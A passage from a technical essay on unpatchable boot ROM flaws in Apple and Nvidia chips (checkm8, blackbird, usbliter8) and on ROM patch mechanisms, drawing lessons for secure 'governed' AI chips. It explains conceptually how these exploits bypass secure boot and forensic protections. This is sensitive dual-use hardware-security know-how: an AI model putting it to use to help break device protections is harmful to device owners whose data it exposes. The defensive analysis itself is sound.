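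The attacker had complete control of the main processor until the next restart. The checkra1n team, which included Todesco and axi0mX, built a jailbreak on checkm8 that let the phone start almost normally and altered each program in memory as it loaded, ending with the kernel. Over the years Apple had added protections against changing the kernel while it runs, but the jailbreak made its changes before those protections started. Todesco compared the result to attacking iOS 8, a version from 2014.

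The exploit also gave access to the chip's encryption engine, and so to the key Apple uses to encrypt its firmware. It could also switch on the hardware debugging port, which lets an engineer stop the processor and inspect its memory. Trail of Bits could not suggest a way to tell whether someone had used checkm8 on a phone. An app could only look for side effects of what that person did next.

### The Secure Enclave as a second barrier

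Before Apple introduced the Secure Enclave with the A7 chip, a boot ROM exploit could expose a user's data. In 2013, Trail of Bits used the 2010 exploit to try passcodes on an iPhone until it found the right one and could read the data. Devices with an A5 or A6 chip are vulnerable to checkm8 and have no Secure Enclave.

*iOS Platform Security* (2026), a set of lecture slides from ISEC at Graz University of Technology, describes the Secure Enclave as a separate processor core on the same chip, with its own operating system. The main processor can exchange messages with the Secure Enclave but cannot read its memory. The keys to the user's files depend partly on the passcode and partly on a secret in the chip, so every passcode guess has to go through the Secure Enclave, which counts failures and imposes growing delays. Apple designed the Secure Enclave to change the secret if an attacker switches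 on the debugging port, which makes the user's files permanently unreadable.

However, the Secure Enclave is not fully separate from the main processor. *Demystifying The Secure Enclave Processor* (Mandt, 2016) found that it has its own encryption engine, random number generator and fuses, but shares the power manager, clock generator, memory controller and external memory chips with the main processor. The shared memory was the weak point on Apple's chips, whereas on the Tegra X1 a shared power supply had helped hackers extract the keys of Nvidia's security processor.

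With checkm8 alone, someone who did not know the passcode could read only the data that the phone leaves accessible before it is first unlocked. According to Elcomsoft's *iOS 14.2, iOS 12.4.9, the Updated checkra1n 0.12 Jailbreak*, that data included account information, a list of installed apps, message drafts and some media files. (Elcomsoft makes software that police and other investigators use to extract data from phones.) Someone who knew the passcode could copy everything, including data that an ordinary backup leaves out.

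In September 2020 Apple used an ordinary software update, iOS 14, to limit what attackers could do with checkm8, even though it could not patch the flaw itself. The checkra1n team reported that the Secure Enclave on the A10 and later chips now checked how the device had started. If the device had started from DFU mode, a request to decrypt user data would crash the device. checkm8 gave no control over the Secure Enclave, so the team could not just remove the check. Devices with an A9 or older chip never received the check.

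### How the barrier fell on the A10

The Secure Enclave's own boot ROM had a flaw, now known as blackbird, which the Chinese hacking group Pangu presented at a conference shortly before iOS 14 came out. The Secure Enclave keeps its working data in a region of the shared memory chips, and the memory controller has to block the main processor from that region. But the main processor itself sets the region's boundaries in the controller early in the boot. The Secure Enclave's boot ROM then checks these settings before it loads anything into the region.

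littlelailo (2020), in *Prove that I had blackbird :)*, explains the error in the check. To save space, the hardware stores each address without its last 12 binary digits, and the ROM restores the full address by shifting the stored number 12 places to the left:

full address = stored number × 2¹²

The Secure Enclave calculates with 32-bit numbers, so the shift keeps only the lowest 20 bits of the stored number and drops any higher ones. The memory controller keeps the higher bits, which the iPhone Wiki's *blackbird Exploit* attributes to the controller's use of 64-bit numbers. An attacker can therefore choose a setting that looks correct to the Secure Enclave but makes the controller guard a different region, leaving the Secure Enclave's real memory open to the main processor. If the ROM had compared the stored number directly with the expected one, without the shift, it would have detected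 the extra bits.

blackbird affects the A8, A9, A10 and T2, and it works only if the attacker already controls the main processor's boot. Before checkm8 it would have been useless to most people. Apple's second root of trust relied on its first to set up the memory protection, and although it did check the result, it checked it wrongly. Like checkm8, the error is in mask ROM and Apple cannot repair it on existing chips.

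The checkra1n team used blackbird to turn off Apple's new check on the A10. The jailbreak officially supported A10 devices under iOS 14 by November 8, 2020, less than two months after the update, according to iClarified's *Checkra1n Jailbreak Updated With Support for iOS 14.2* (2020). Investigators also benefited, because Elcomsoft could now copy all the data from an iPhone 7. Elcomsoft's *checkm8 Extraction* notes that this still required the passcode, even with two boot ROMs broken.

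### How the barrier held on the A11

Nobody has published a comparable exploit for the Secure Enclave in the A11, the chip in the iPhone 8 and iPhone X. Katalov (2022) writes in *iOS 16* that an investigator who knew the passcode could still get around the iOS 14 check on these phones by starting the phone normally, removing the passcode in the settings and then using checkm8 as before. Removing the passcode destroyed some data, such as Apple Pay transactions, and altered the device, which is a drawback for evidence in court.

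iOS 16 closed the gap in September 2022. When a phone starts from DFU, the Secure Enclave disables certain keys. As Elcomsoft's *The Implications of Resetting the Screen Lock Passcode in iOS Forensics* explains, removing the passcode had previously made the user's data independent of those keys. Under iOS 16 the data on an A11 phone goes on depending on them if the user has set a passcode at any time since the phone was last wiped. Nearly everyone sets a passcode, so checkm8 became almost useless for extracting data from these phones. Elcomsoft, which had a commercial interest in the opposite result, called them "practically invulnerable" to the exploit.

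Some of Elcomsoft's competitors had already announced that their tools worked with iOS 16, based on the test versions, but the change appeared only in the final release. Whether or not Apple intended this, attackers could not study the defence in advance, as they had done with the iBoot repair in the iOS 12 betas. According to Elcomsoft's *checkm8 for iOS 16.2 and Windows-based iOS Low-Level Extraction*, investigators could still extract data from vulnerable iPads that ran the corresponding version of iPadOS.

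On the A12, Apple built a similar defence into the hardware. The main boot ROM records in a special register that it is about to enter DFU. Apple's *Protecting keys in alternate boot modes* explains that the Secure Enclave's boot ROM then locks a setting that it needs to calculate the passcode-protected keys, and no software can change the setting while the lock is on. The design is good because the main processor writes the record before it accepts any data over USB, so an attacker who takes over DFU should be too late to prevent it.

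The A11 is the best evidence from Apple's chips that a second root of trust can contain a break of the first. Apple could still update the firmware on its Secure Enclave, which could detect how the main processor had started. The defence worked even against people who had both the phone and its passcode, a position close to that of a governed chip's owner. But it protected only data, and the owner of an iPhone X can still use checkm8 to run any software on the main processor, which no update will change. On a governed chip, a similar second processor could protect an attestation key and refuse to sign anything after a recovery boot, but it could not enforce a usage limit that the main processor's firmware was supposed to apply, unless the chip needed something from the second processor to work.

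### The T2 chip in Macs

Apple put the T2 into Macs with Intel processors to make them more secure. It encrypts the disk, checks the operating system before it starts and handles the keyboard. The T2 is closely related to the A10 and has both of that chip's boot ROM flaws. In August 2020, Todesco showed blackbird running on a Mac with a T2, according to iDownloadBlog's *Luca Todesco teases SEPROM code execution with checkra1n*.

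ironPeak's *Crouching T2, Hidden Danger* (2020), a report by a security consultancy, sets out the consequences. An attacker with control of the T2 could remove the lock that makes a stolen Mac unusable and choose which additions to the kernel the Mac would accept. They could not immediately read a disk protected by FileVault, Apple's disk encryption, because they would still need the user's password. But the user types that password on a keyboard that the T2 controls, so the attacker could record it. Apple had put the disk encryption and the entry of its password behind the same boot ROM, and one break exposed both. (On whether the T2 had the check from iOS 14, the sources disagree. ironPeak describes it as present and bypassed with blackbird, while the checkra1n team lists the T2 among the exceptions.)

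The limits that made checkm8 tolerable on a phone were weaker on a Mac. A user has to press a deliberate combination of buttons to put an iPhone into DFU, but ironPeak's *macOS Big Sur, the T2rminator?* (2020) reports that a device plugged into a Mac's USB-C port could put the T2 into DFU by itself, by sending special messages over the charging connection, so a doctored charger or cable would be enough. The exploit still did not survive a restart of the T2, but the T2 keeps running when the user shuts down the Mac, so malicious code could last much longer than the user would expect. An update in late 2020 confined the damage to a single boot of the T2 but did not remove either flaw.

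The company Passware later sold police and private investigators a tool that guesses the passwords of Macs with a T2. 9to5Mac reported that it bypassed the chip's limit on the number of attempts. Passware did not disclose which vulnerability it used, so the link to checkm8 and blackbird is likely but unconfirmed. The tool has to run on the T2 of the Mac under attack, at 10 to 20 guesses per second:

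10 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 to 20 guesses = 360,000 to 720,000 guesses

This is enough to try a long list of common passwords, and 9to5Mac reports that a typical password takes 10 hours to crack. A password of eight random lower-case letters has about 209 billion possibilities, which would take 330 to 660 years to exhaust. Although the attempt limit had failed, attackers still could not move the guessing to faster computers, presumably because it requires a secret that never leaves the chip. If a limit on guessing has to survive a broken boot ROM, one based on slow hardware and a secret locked in the chip looks more dependable than a counter kept by software.

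ironPeak contacted Apple in August 2020 and had received no answer by October. One of the T2 researchers had pointed out the likely effect on the chip in October 2019, nine days after checkm8 came out. Passware's list of Macs it can attack nevertheless includes models that Apple introduced in 2020.

### Who used checkm8 afterwards

Hobbyists were the most visible users. With checkra1n, they could install apps that Apple had not approved. Todesco's team had to adapt the tool to new versions of iOS, such as iOS 14, but no update could close the entry point in the boot ROM. The team also hoped to let owners boot Linux on an iPhone.

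Checkm8 gave security researchers access to devices that Apple had kept closed. Previously, they could use a debugger on an iPhone only if they had a prototype from inside Apple, which was extremely hard to get. With checkm8, an old iPhone and a special cable were enough. Researchers could also decrypt Apple's firmware and copy the boot ROM to look for further mistakes. *Revealing and Extending the T2*, by the T2 development team, credits checkm8 with making its work on the Mac's security chip possible, and concludes that the T2 created more problems than it solved. The public therefore learned about weaknesses that otherwise only Apple, or people who keep such things to themselves, would have known.

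Forensic companies were interested in checkm8 from the start. Todesco's list of contributors to checkra1n includes several people from Cellebrite, which sells phone-extraction tools to police forces. Trail of Bits wrote that it would not be surprised if Cellebrite had already been using the vulnerability. It urged journalists, activists and politicians to move to a phone with an A12 or later chip, and to choose a long passcode of letters and numbers whichever phone they had. The passcode advice has held up better than the chip advice, because usbliter8, an exploit for the boot ROMs of the A12 and A13, was published in June 2026. Elcomsoft's *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* (2026) describes how the company was adapting its software to the exploit a month later.

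## How Apple's boot ROM was broken again in 2026

The A12 was the first iPhone chip that checkm8 could not break, and for almost eight years after it went on sale, nobody published an exploit for its boot ROM. On June 18, 2026, the Spanish security firm Paradigm Shift published *Introducing usbliter8*, which describes an exploit for the boot ROMs of the A12 and A13, which Apple used in phones, and the S4 and S5, which it used mainly in watches.

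TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years targets chips still running* (2026) lists the iPhone XS, the iPhone 11, the Apple Watch Series 4 and 5, the first Apple Watch SE and the HomePod mini among the affected devices. With checkm8 and the new exploit, attackers can break the boot ROM of every iPhone from the 4S to the 11. Apple still supports the iPhone 11 in iOS 27. According to Elcomsoft, the A12X and A12Z also have the flaw, although Paradigm Shift did not write code for them.

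Like the earlier exploits, usbliter8 works over USB while the device is in recovery mode (DFU), before any signature check. This time, though, the error was in hardware. Apple's chips used a USB controller designed by Synopsys, and that controller could write outside the memory Apple had allocated to it. One setting in the boot ROM determined whether those writes could do any damage.

### A pointer that moves back too far

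Every USB control request begins with a setup packet, which describes the computer's request to the device. The USB standard fixes this packet's length at 8 bytes. The device's USB controller writes each packet straight into the chip's memory by DMA. The boot ROM sets the location by putting a buffer's address into one of the controller's registers. After each write, the controller adds the size of the stored data to that register, so the register tracks the controller's current position in memory.

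The controller stores up to three setup packets in a row. When a fourth arrives, it returns to the start of the buffer and reuses the space. It does this by subtracting 24 from the address, which is correct if each of the three packets took up 8 bytes. But the controller also accepts packets that are too short, and it stores data in units of 4 bytes. Three short packets that take up 4 bytes each move the address forward by only 12:

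| Event | Address with 8-byte packets | Address with 4-byte packets |
|---|---|---|
| Start | buffer + 0 | buffer + 0 |
| After the first packet | buffer + 8 | buffer + 4 |
| After the second packet | buffer + 16 | buffer + 8 |
| After the third packet | buffer + 24 | buffer + 12 |
| A fourth arrives and the controller subtracts 24 | buffer + 0 | buffer − 12 |

The controller writes the fourth packet 12 bytes before the buffer begins. Each further round of short packets moves the write another 12 bytes down, so an attacker can work backward, overwriting whatever the boot ROM keeps below the buffer. This is a buffer underflow. On the Tegra X1, the faulty copy ran past the upper end of its buffer instead.

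The controller's designers had at least three simple ways to avoid the error. They could have made the controller reject any setup packet that was not 8 bytes long, subtract the amount it had actually added, or save the starting address and return to it. They seem to have relied on the host computer to follow the USB standard, as Nvidia's programmers did when they let the host choose the length of a reply.

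Testing an iPhone from an ordinary computer would not have revealed this flaw because, according to Elcomsoft, the packets are so malformed that a normal USB controller cannot send them. The attacker needs a small microcontroller board that produces the signals on the USB wires directly, bypassing the board's own USB controller. On most devices, checkm8 needed only a computer. It needed a microcontroller on the A5, but even there a standard USB controller could send the packets. Anyone who tests a recovery mode before manufacture therefore needs equipment that can send individual packets that violate the USB protocol.

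The extra board is a weak barrier to attackers. The Hacker News' *Unpatchable 'usbliter8' Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain* (2026) reports that the exploit finishes in under two seconds once the board is connected.

### Why the A11 and the A14 escaped

Paradigm Shift believes the bug is inherent in the Synopsys controller. Whether an attacker can exploit it depends on how the boot ROM manages the controller, and Apple changed that management from one generation to the next.

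On the A11, the boot ROM's USB driver (the code that operates the controller) resets the address to the start of the buffer after every packet, so errors from the controller's faulty subtraction never accumulate. On the A12 and A13, the driver no longer resets the address.

The A12 and A13 also have a filter between the USB controller and memory, which Apple calls the DART, that can restrict the addresses the controller may use. Their boot ROMs leave it in bypass mode, so it lets every write through. Paradigm Shift found that the boot ROM appears to configure the filter correctly from the A14 onward, which makes the bug unexploitable.

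Apple's reason for dropping the reset after the A11 is unknown. An engineer tidying the driver could easily have thought it redundant, because the controller was supposed to return to the start by itself. The A12 was also the first chip in which Apple had fixed at least one of the USB bugs behind checkm8, so both changes may have come from the same revision of the USB code. If so, Apple removed one unpatchable flaw and exposed another in that revision. Code that has run safely in millions of devices may be safe because of a line whose purpose nobody remembers, so a maker revising a boot ROM has to review deletions as carefully as additions.

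The A11's reset happens to cancel this particular bug but would not stop a different one. A memory filter limits the damage from any stray write by the USB controller, even if nobody has discovered the cause, so it is the better protection for code that cannot change later. Memory filters generally work in blocks of several kilobytes, so designers should give the USB buffer a block to itself. Otherwise, the controller could still overwrite whatever shares the block.

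Apple also kept selling the flawed chips after it had one without the flaw. In October 2020, it introduced the HomePod mini, which uses the flawed S5, at the same event as the iPhone 12, which uses the sound A14. Apple may not have known that the new setting fixed a vulnerability. But a maker that strengthens the boot ROM of its newest chip should consider revising the older chips it still produces.

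### The risk in a bought-in block

Most chip makers license finished designs for common functions such as USB, much as a programmer uses a library. This saves years of work, and a design that many customers have used is likely to have fewer faults than a new one. But the root of trust then depends on another company's circuit, which the chip maker may know less about than its own code.

Reading the boot ROM's code would not have revealed the error in the A12, because the code gave the controller a correct address and the controller later wrote somewhere else. A reviewer would have had to know how the controller behaves when it receives packets that the USB standard forbids. An engineer at Synopsys could not have judged the bug's severity from the controller alone, because it depended on each customer's driver and memory filter. The flaw came from how these parts worked together, and only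 Apple was in a position to test that.

Attackers can learn about a licensed block from other companies' products. Apple doesn't publish its boot ROM code or the details of its USB hardware, but Paradigm Shift points out that one can infer how the Synopsys controller works from existing drivers, such as those in the Linux kernel, whose source code is public. Leaked iBoot source code had similarly helped people study checkm8.

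Paradigm Shift has confirmed the bug only on Apple's chips, but thinks it may affect many other devices, though only under specific circumstances. Every other maker that uses the controller now has to check its own boot ROM for the two conditions that together would give it the same problem as Apple: an address that the driver does not restore and a filter that is missing or off.

An AI chip in a data centre may have no USB port that matters, but it has other interfaces that write to memory by DMA, such as the connection to the host server and the network links to other chips. Makers often license the designs for these too. Whoever specifies a governed chip could ask for a list of every block that can write to memory while the boot ROM is running, with each block's supplier and the filter setting that confines it. The boot ROM should start with all such writes forbidden and open only the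 areas it needs. Any block the boot ROM does not need should stay off until later firmware, which the maker can update, is ready to manage it.

### What the newer defences achieved

An attacker who can write below the USB buffer still has to turn that into control of the processor. Paradigm Shift calls this process "straightforward" on the A12. The boot ROM had placed the buffer shortly after the stack of its USB code, so the writes soon reached a stored return address.

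The A13 defends against this with pointer authentication. When the processor stores a return address, it adds a short cryptographic code, which it checks before using the address. An attacker can still overwrite the address but cannot calculate the matching code. The boot ROM also verifies checksums on its records of allocated memory, which can reveal tampering with them. Paradigm Shift had to combine several techniques to get around these checks.

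The exploit succeeded because the protection was incomplete. As far as the researchers could tell, the boot ROM signs only the return addresses on the stack. Other data in memory also determines what the processor does next. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* (2026) reports that the exploit finally took control by changing how the chip responds to an interrupt, a signal from hardware that needs attention. Signing the other data too would have made the attack harder, perhaps much harder.

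Pointer authentication is more valuable in software that the maker can update. Delaying an attacker by three months may be enough there, because the maker can find and fix the underlying bug in that time. In a boot ROM, the same delay happens only once. After that, the exploit works on every chip of that model for as long as the chips are in use, and others can download it without repeating the work.

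There is no evidence from the dates that signing return addresses delayed the public break, since the A12, which lacks this defence, and the A13, which has it, were publicly broken on the same day. The obscurity of the bug more likely kept both chips safe from published attacks for so long. The A13's defences were not a response to the publication of checkm8, because the iPhone 11, which uses the A13, went on sale a week earlier. Of the changes Apple made from 2019 on, the correct filter setting in the A14 is the one that stopped this attack, and it did so before the attacker could corrupt anything.

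Attackers who cannot find a usable bug in a boot ROM's USB code can try other methods, such as interfering with the chip's voltage. TechSpot mentions a recent boot ROM exploit that required this on Microsoft's Xbox One, a console long considered unhackable. It was much harder than the attacks on iPhones, but the owner of a governed chip could attempt it too.

### What the exploit opens

With usbliter8, an attacker can run code before iOS loads, skip the signature checks and start modified system software. As with checkm8, the attacker needs physical access to the device and has to repeat the attack after each restart.

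The exploit does not directly compromise the Secure Enclave, though Paradigm Shift warns that control of the boot ROM can enable wider attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The A12's hardware lock on the passcode-protected keys should also still work, because usbliter8 works only in DFU mode and the boot ROM records the switch to DFU before it accepts any data over USB. If the lock does work, someone who seizes a phone can gain full control of its main processor but still cannot read most of the owner's files.

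Paradigm Shift shared its findings with Apple's product security team before publishing them and coordinated the release with it, according to 9to5Mac's *New unpatchable exploit targets Apple devices with A12 and A13 chips*. Apple can't repair a boot ROM even with advance notice, and Paradigm Shift advised owners to move to newer hardware. Apple did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment in July.

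Forensic companies moved faster. Elcomsoft began work as soon as the exploit appeared and published its own version for the A12 on July 15, less than four weeks later. After taking control, Paradigm Shift's code could only enable the chip's debugging port, which hardly anyone outside Apple has the right tools to use, and start software in a raw format that standard restore programs do not handle. Elcomsoft's changes gave the A12 exploit about the same capabilities as the tools built on checkm8. The company released its version for free because it wanted other developers to adopt it before several incompatible ones were circulating. It had not yet released versions for the A13 or the watch chips.

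The first published version of an exploit is therefore a poor guide to what attackers will be able to do. A maker assessing the damage from a boot ROM flaw should assume from the first day that attackers can completely control the affected processor.

### The lawsuit over who knew first

Paradigm Shift may not have been the first company to have the exploit. On July 7, 2026, Magnet Forensics, a Canadian company that sells phone-extraction tools, filed a lawsuit in federal court in Georgia against Paradigm Shift and an engineer who had worked for Magnet as a contractor. Both companies develop hacking tools for government customers such as the police, according to *iPhone hacking firm sues ex-worker over alleged theft of secrets* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star.

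Magnet alleges that the engineer worked on the same flaw for months between November 2023 and November 2024, as part of a secret project called MSG, and later took part in Paradigm Shift's research. 9to5Mac's *New lawsuit alleges unpatchable Apple chip exploit was developed using stolen trade* (2026) quotes the complaint's description of usbliter8 as "in substance, the same capability". Magnet is seeking compensation and an order barring further use or disclosure of its alleged trade secrets. Neither Paradigm Shift nor the engineer immediately responded to Bloomberg's questions.

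On July 21, Judge Victoria Calvert ordered Paradigm Shift to take down its article, code and related materials. According to Cult of Mac's *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline*, she refused Magnet's request to search the defendants' computers and accounts, leaving that to the normal exchange of evidence. She noted that the engineer might have re-created the exploit from memory, without copying files. MacRumors' *Lawsuit Filed After Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Hit With New Unpatchable* (2026) confirmed that the article was gone by July 24. The order, the latest reported step in the case, is an emergency measure and does not settle whether Magnet's allegation is true.

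The order came 33 days after publication. By then Elcomsoft had released a modified copy of the code, so the order can hardly have kept the exploit from anyone who wanted it. But it removed the clearest explanation of the bug from the place where other users of the Synopsys controller would look for it.

### What private possession means for a flaw nobody can fix

If Magnet's account is accurate, it had the flaw by November 2024, at least 19 months before Apple's customers learned of it. Paradigm Shift may have found the same flaw independently, in which case two companies discovered it within a few years. Magnet may instead be wrong that the two flaws are the same, and have another way into these phones that remains secret. In each case, a company could break into iPhones with these chips while the public believed their boot ROMs were sound. The evidence for this is Magnet's own complaint.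 Magnet had a commercial reason to word it strongly, but little to gain by inventing a secret it would then have to prove in court.

The complaint also casts some doubt on how well the Secure Enclave protected data. Magnet says its customers used the capability to recover data that they could not otherwise have reached. This might be only the limited data accessible on a locked phone, or data from phones whose passcode the police knew. Magnet could also have combined the boot ROM flaw with a second, undisclosed one. The absence of a published exploit for the A12's Secure Enclave is weak evidence that none exists.

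Magnet argues that publication harmed it by alerting Apple, which could now potentially fix the flaw. Apple cannot fix it in phones already sold and could at most build defences around it, as it did against checkm8 in iOS 14 and iOS 16. Magnet was probably harmed more by competitors such as Elcomsoft obtaining the same capability for free.

Anyone who keeps an ordinary flaw secret has to expect the maker to fix it eventually, perhaps by accident. A boot ROM flaw keeps its value until people stop using the chip, so a company that finds one has a reason to stay silent for years. It is hard to keep a secret that long. Employees leave and take their knowledge with them, as Magnet alleges happened here, and some sell it. The Star reports that in 2025 a man who had worked for the US military contractor L3Harris pleaded guilty to stealing hacking tools and selling them to a Russian broker. He was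 sentenced to more than seven years in prison. A maker that learns which flaws stolen tools use can usually fix them with an update, but it can't fix a flaw in the boot ROM that way, so every later buyer of the tool can keep using it.

Forensic companies leave evidence of what they can break into, because they have to tell customers what their products can do. 404 Media's *Leaked Documents Show What Phones Secretive Tech ‘Graykey’ Can Unlock* used such documents to report how much data Magnet's tool could retrieve from different iPhones. The owner of a governed chip who finds or buys an exploit has no customers to inform. They would use it privately on their own hardware, and would lose the benefit if anyone found out. A regulator who counts published exploits will therefore underestimate how many chips their owners can control, and the error is likely to grow as the chips age.

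The maker or the regulator can influence some of this before a chip goes on sale. They can offer a reward large enough to compete with private buyers, which could mean a very large sum for a chip that enforces rules on valuable computing. They can also make sure that researchers may lawfully report a flaw in the root of trust to them, even if a former employer regards the knowledge as its property. The Georgia case concerns public disclosure. A confidential report to the party that relies on the chip would do much less damage to a company like Magnet, and it would let that party stop trusting the affected chips.

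## Building a patch route into a boot ROM

The Tegra X1 can correct its boot ROM with patches, which are small corrections stored outside the ROM. Hardware substitutes a patch for the faulty instructions as the processor reads them. The Switch already carried twelve patches, and in 2018 the factory added a new one to keep the USB flaw out of later consoles. Press reports called the flaw unpatchable, which was true of consoles already sold.

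### How the Tegra X1 replaces an instruction

Switchbrew's *Fuses* (2024), a reference page by Switch hackers, documents the mechanism from data that they read out of a console. The chip sets aside 2,560 fuses for patches, or 80 words of 32 bits each. One patch entry takes up one word. The upper half gives a location in the ROM, and the lower half gives 16 bits to put there, enough for one short instruction. Instructions start only at even addresses, so the entry stores half the distance from the start of the ROM. The entry that fixed the USB flaw works out as follows:

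```
entry in the fuses:   0x3B4D2100
location:             0x3B4D × 2 = 0x769A bytes from the start of the ROM
replacement:          0x2100, the instruction "set register R1 to 0"
```

At power-on, code in the ROM reads the patch entries from the fuses and loads them into a block of matching hardware. From then on, this hardware checks each ROM address the boot processor reads against the addresses in those entries. If it finds a match, the processor receives the replacement instead of the ROM's contents. The hardware can replace data as well as instructions, and the ROM never changes.

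Few corrections fit into one instruction. A longer correction replaces the original instruction with a supervisor call, which interrupts the program and carries a number from 0 to 255. The fuses also hold extra code, which the ROM copies into working memory during boot. When the processor reaches the supervisor call, a short routine uses the number to jump to the right place in the extra code. That code makes the correction, does what the replaced instruction would have done, and returns to the ROM.

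### Twelve patches in 320 bytes

The original twelve patches had these purposes:

| Patch | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 0 | clock settings for new hardware |
| 2, 3, 5 | USB settings, and a wait in the USB code that could fail |
| 1, 4 | values that the chip needs when it wakes from sleep |
| 7, 8, 11 | security errors in the code that wakes the chip |
| 9, 10 | changes to a 256-bit key |
| 6 | debugging permissions |

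About half of the patches only made the hardware work properly. According to Switchbrew, most Tegra X1 devices carry the first eight, and the last four are exclusive to the Switch.

Patch 7 fixed the same kind of mistake as the USB flaw. When the chip woke from sleep, the ROM copied a program into working memory without limiting its length, and the patch added a limit. Someone had therefore found one unchecked copy in this ROM and used scarce fuses to fix it, while another remained in the recovery code. A search for similar copies at that point might have caught that one too.

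The patches nearly filled the space. Going by the addresses in Switchbrew's listing, the extra code is 260 bytes long:

12 entries × 4 bytes + 260 bytes of extra code = 308 bytes, out of 320

The remaining 12 bytes also have to hold the error-correcting codes, which let the ROM recover from a misread fuse, and the length of each group of patches, so the Switch went on sale with almost no room for another patch.

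### Why sold consoles could not use it

The factory burns a production fuse to mark a chip as part of a finished product. According to Temkin, burning this fuse permanently locked the patch fuses.

The lock did not cover every fuse. Nintendo's system updates still burn fuses on consoles that have already been sold, to stop owners from going back to older software. Each version requires a certain number of burnt fuses, from one in version 1.0.0 to 19 in version 17.0.0. If the bootloader finds too few, it turns on fuse programming, burns the missing ones and restarts. If it finds too many, the software is out of date and the bootloader stops. The hardware could therefore burn fuses after sale, but the patch fuses were locked by design.

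If the patch fuses had stayed writable after sale, Nintendo could have tried to send out the fix in an update, but it might not have fitted. On new consoles, the fix replaced patch 3. Sold consoles could not make the same swap, because the old patch 3 had burnt several fuses that the new one needs intact, and a burnt fuse cannot be restored. The fix would have needed an unused entry, and there was little or no space left for one. A patch route that stays open after sale is therefore useful only if the maker has left space in it for later patches.

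### The two factory fixes of 2018

Nintendo's first corrected consoles avoided the faulty code by using a different USB controller. The Tegra X1 has two, and a fuse determines which one recovery mode uses. The original consoles used the older USB 2.0 controller, while the first corrected batch used the newer one, XUSB. Temkin's reconstruction of the ROM shows that it selects a separate set of USB functions for each controller, so the XUSB functions presumably lacked the mistake. If Switchbrew's account is right, this first batch needed only a different fuse setting, although Atmosphère described the corrected consoles of June 2018 as having ROM patches.

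A second batch did get a new ROM patch. It replaced patch 3, which had corrected a wait in the XUSB code. Switchbrew mentions the XUSB setting only for the first batch, so the second probably went back to the USB 2.0 controller and no longer needed the old patch.

The new patch consists of the single instruction decoded above, which sets the upper byte of the USB request's 16-bit length field to zero:

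length used = length requested mod 256, which is at most 255

An attacker needs a copy of tens of thousands of bytes to overwrite the stack, so 255 is far too few. (The September 2019 version of Switchbrew's *Fuses* says that the patch clears the "upper 16 bits" of the field. That can't be right, because the field has only 16 bits and clearing them all would leave a length of zero. The 2024 version says 8.)

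The patch is crude. A computer that asks for exactly 256 bytes will get none. The patch also leaves Nvidia's faulty rule in place, so a request for a two-byte status can presumably still return up to 253 bytes of adjacent memory. But Temkin had found the same mistake in the replies to three different requests, and changing the length itself covers all three with one entry. This was a sensible compromise given how little space there was.

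### How the successor chip used its patches

Nvidia's successor to the Tegra X1, which hackers call Mariko, needed a patch to its patch loader. The loader reads downward from a fixed point in the fuses, and on the new chip it would have reached fuses reserved for another purpose after 16 words. The first patch makes the loader jump to more fuses elsewhere on the chip when it reaches the end of the original space. This works only because the ROM applies the first group of patches before it reads the next.

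The ten patches that follow are mostly defences, unlike those on the original chip. One stops the ROM's copying routine from overwriting the stack, which would block the class of attack that broke the Tegra X1. Another erases a bootloader from working memory if it fails its signature check. A third doubles the range of the random delays in the ROM, which makes fault injection harder to time.

Two patches together protect the signature check in recovery mode. The first stores a known value on the stack before the check. The second stops the chip if that value is unchanged afterward. Switchbrew presumes this is meant to catch an attacker who uses fault injection to skip the check.

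The list also includes patches that work around two plain mistakes. The ROM called one function with the wrong arguments, and some consoles left the factory without a fuse that turns on a protection for saved data. Mariko shows that a patch route, even one that closes at the factory, lets a maker add defences and repair oversights after the ROM design is final, without paying for a chip revision.

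### What a patch can do in the wrong hands

Whoever can write ROM patches can change anything the ROM does. The 2019 version of Switchbrew's page labels patch 6 "a factory backdoor" because it lets a fuse control the chip's debugging permissions. The 2024 version drops the label with good reason, since the code it lists can only remove permissions. The fuse disables all five debugging signals on retail consoles and leaves them on in development units. Still, a patch of the same size could have granted those permissions, and only someone who decoded the fuses would have known.

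Patches 9 and 10 each change 16 bits of a key stored in the ROM. This points to a less obvious risk, because the same hardware could replace part of a public key or the result of the comparison that uses it. A specification that calls a key immutable because it is in mask ROM is therefore incomplete unless it also states who can patch the ROM.

The best-documented failure of a patch route is in the LPC55S69, a microcontroller from the Dutch chip maker NXP. Oxide Computer, a US server maker, was evaluating the chip as the root of trust for its machines. *Exploiting Undocumented Hardware Blocks in the LPC55S69* (Abbott, 2021) describes how Oxide found a patch controller that NXP's manual did not mention.

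Oxide found the vulnerability by accident. In *Another LPC55 ROM Vulnerability* (2022), an episode of the podcast Oxide and Friends, Oxide engineer Abbott explains that she had ruined a stack of chips by programming their settings incorrectly. NXP had left the ROM readable, so she disassembled its code to find out what had gone wrong. The code used some hardware addresses that were missing from the manual. A spreadsheet attached to one of NXP's PDF files labeled that region "ROM patcher".

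NXP's design resembles Nvidia's, but it stores the patches in a protected part of the chip's flash instead of in fuses. During boot, the ROM copies them into the controller, which can replace 32-bit words or redirect the processor to longer code in working memory. (Abbott gives the number of words as 16 in one place and eight in another.)

The controller was flawed because it kept accepting new patches from any program after boot. The LPC55S69 is supposed to isolate sensitive software with two boundaries, one between secure and non-secure code and another between privileged and unprivileged code. *CVE-2021-31532*, the flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), confirms that software on either side of each boundary could reach the controller and that patches needed no signature.

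This mattered because the LPC55S69 also uses its ROM after boot. Secure software calls ROM functions to write to flash and to check whether firmware is authentic. Abbott changed the authenticity check so that it approved any firmware. A program with no privileges could take control of the most trusted software on the chip by altering a function that this software relied on.

Secure boot remained intact, because a reset clears any patches that software has added. The chip designer Arm had foreseen the general danger. It makes a similar patching unit for debugging but forbids chip makers to include it in chips with this kind of secure and non-secure division. The patching unit in NXP's chips was NXP's own design.

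Abbott thought the right repair would be a lock that blocks access to the controller after boot until the next reset, but the hardware had none. Customers could block access with the chip's memory protection, but they had no reason to do so while the controller was undocumented. Oxide reported the flaw on December 16, 2020, and published it 135 days later, after NXP had asked for an extension. On the podcast, Oxide's engineers complained that NXP had at first downplayed the problem and asked them to show what an attacker could do with it.

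### A patch route that did not reach the customer

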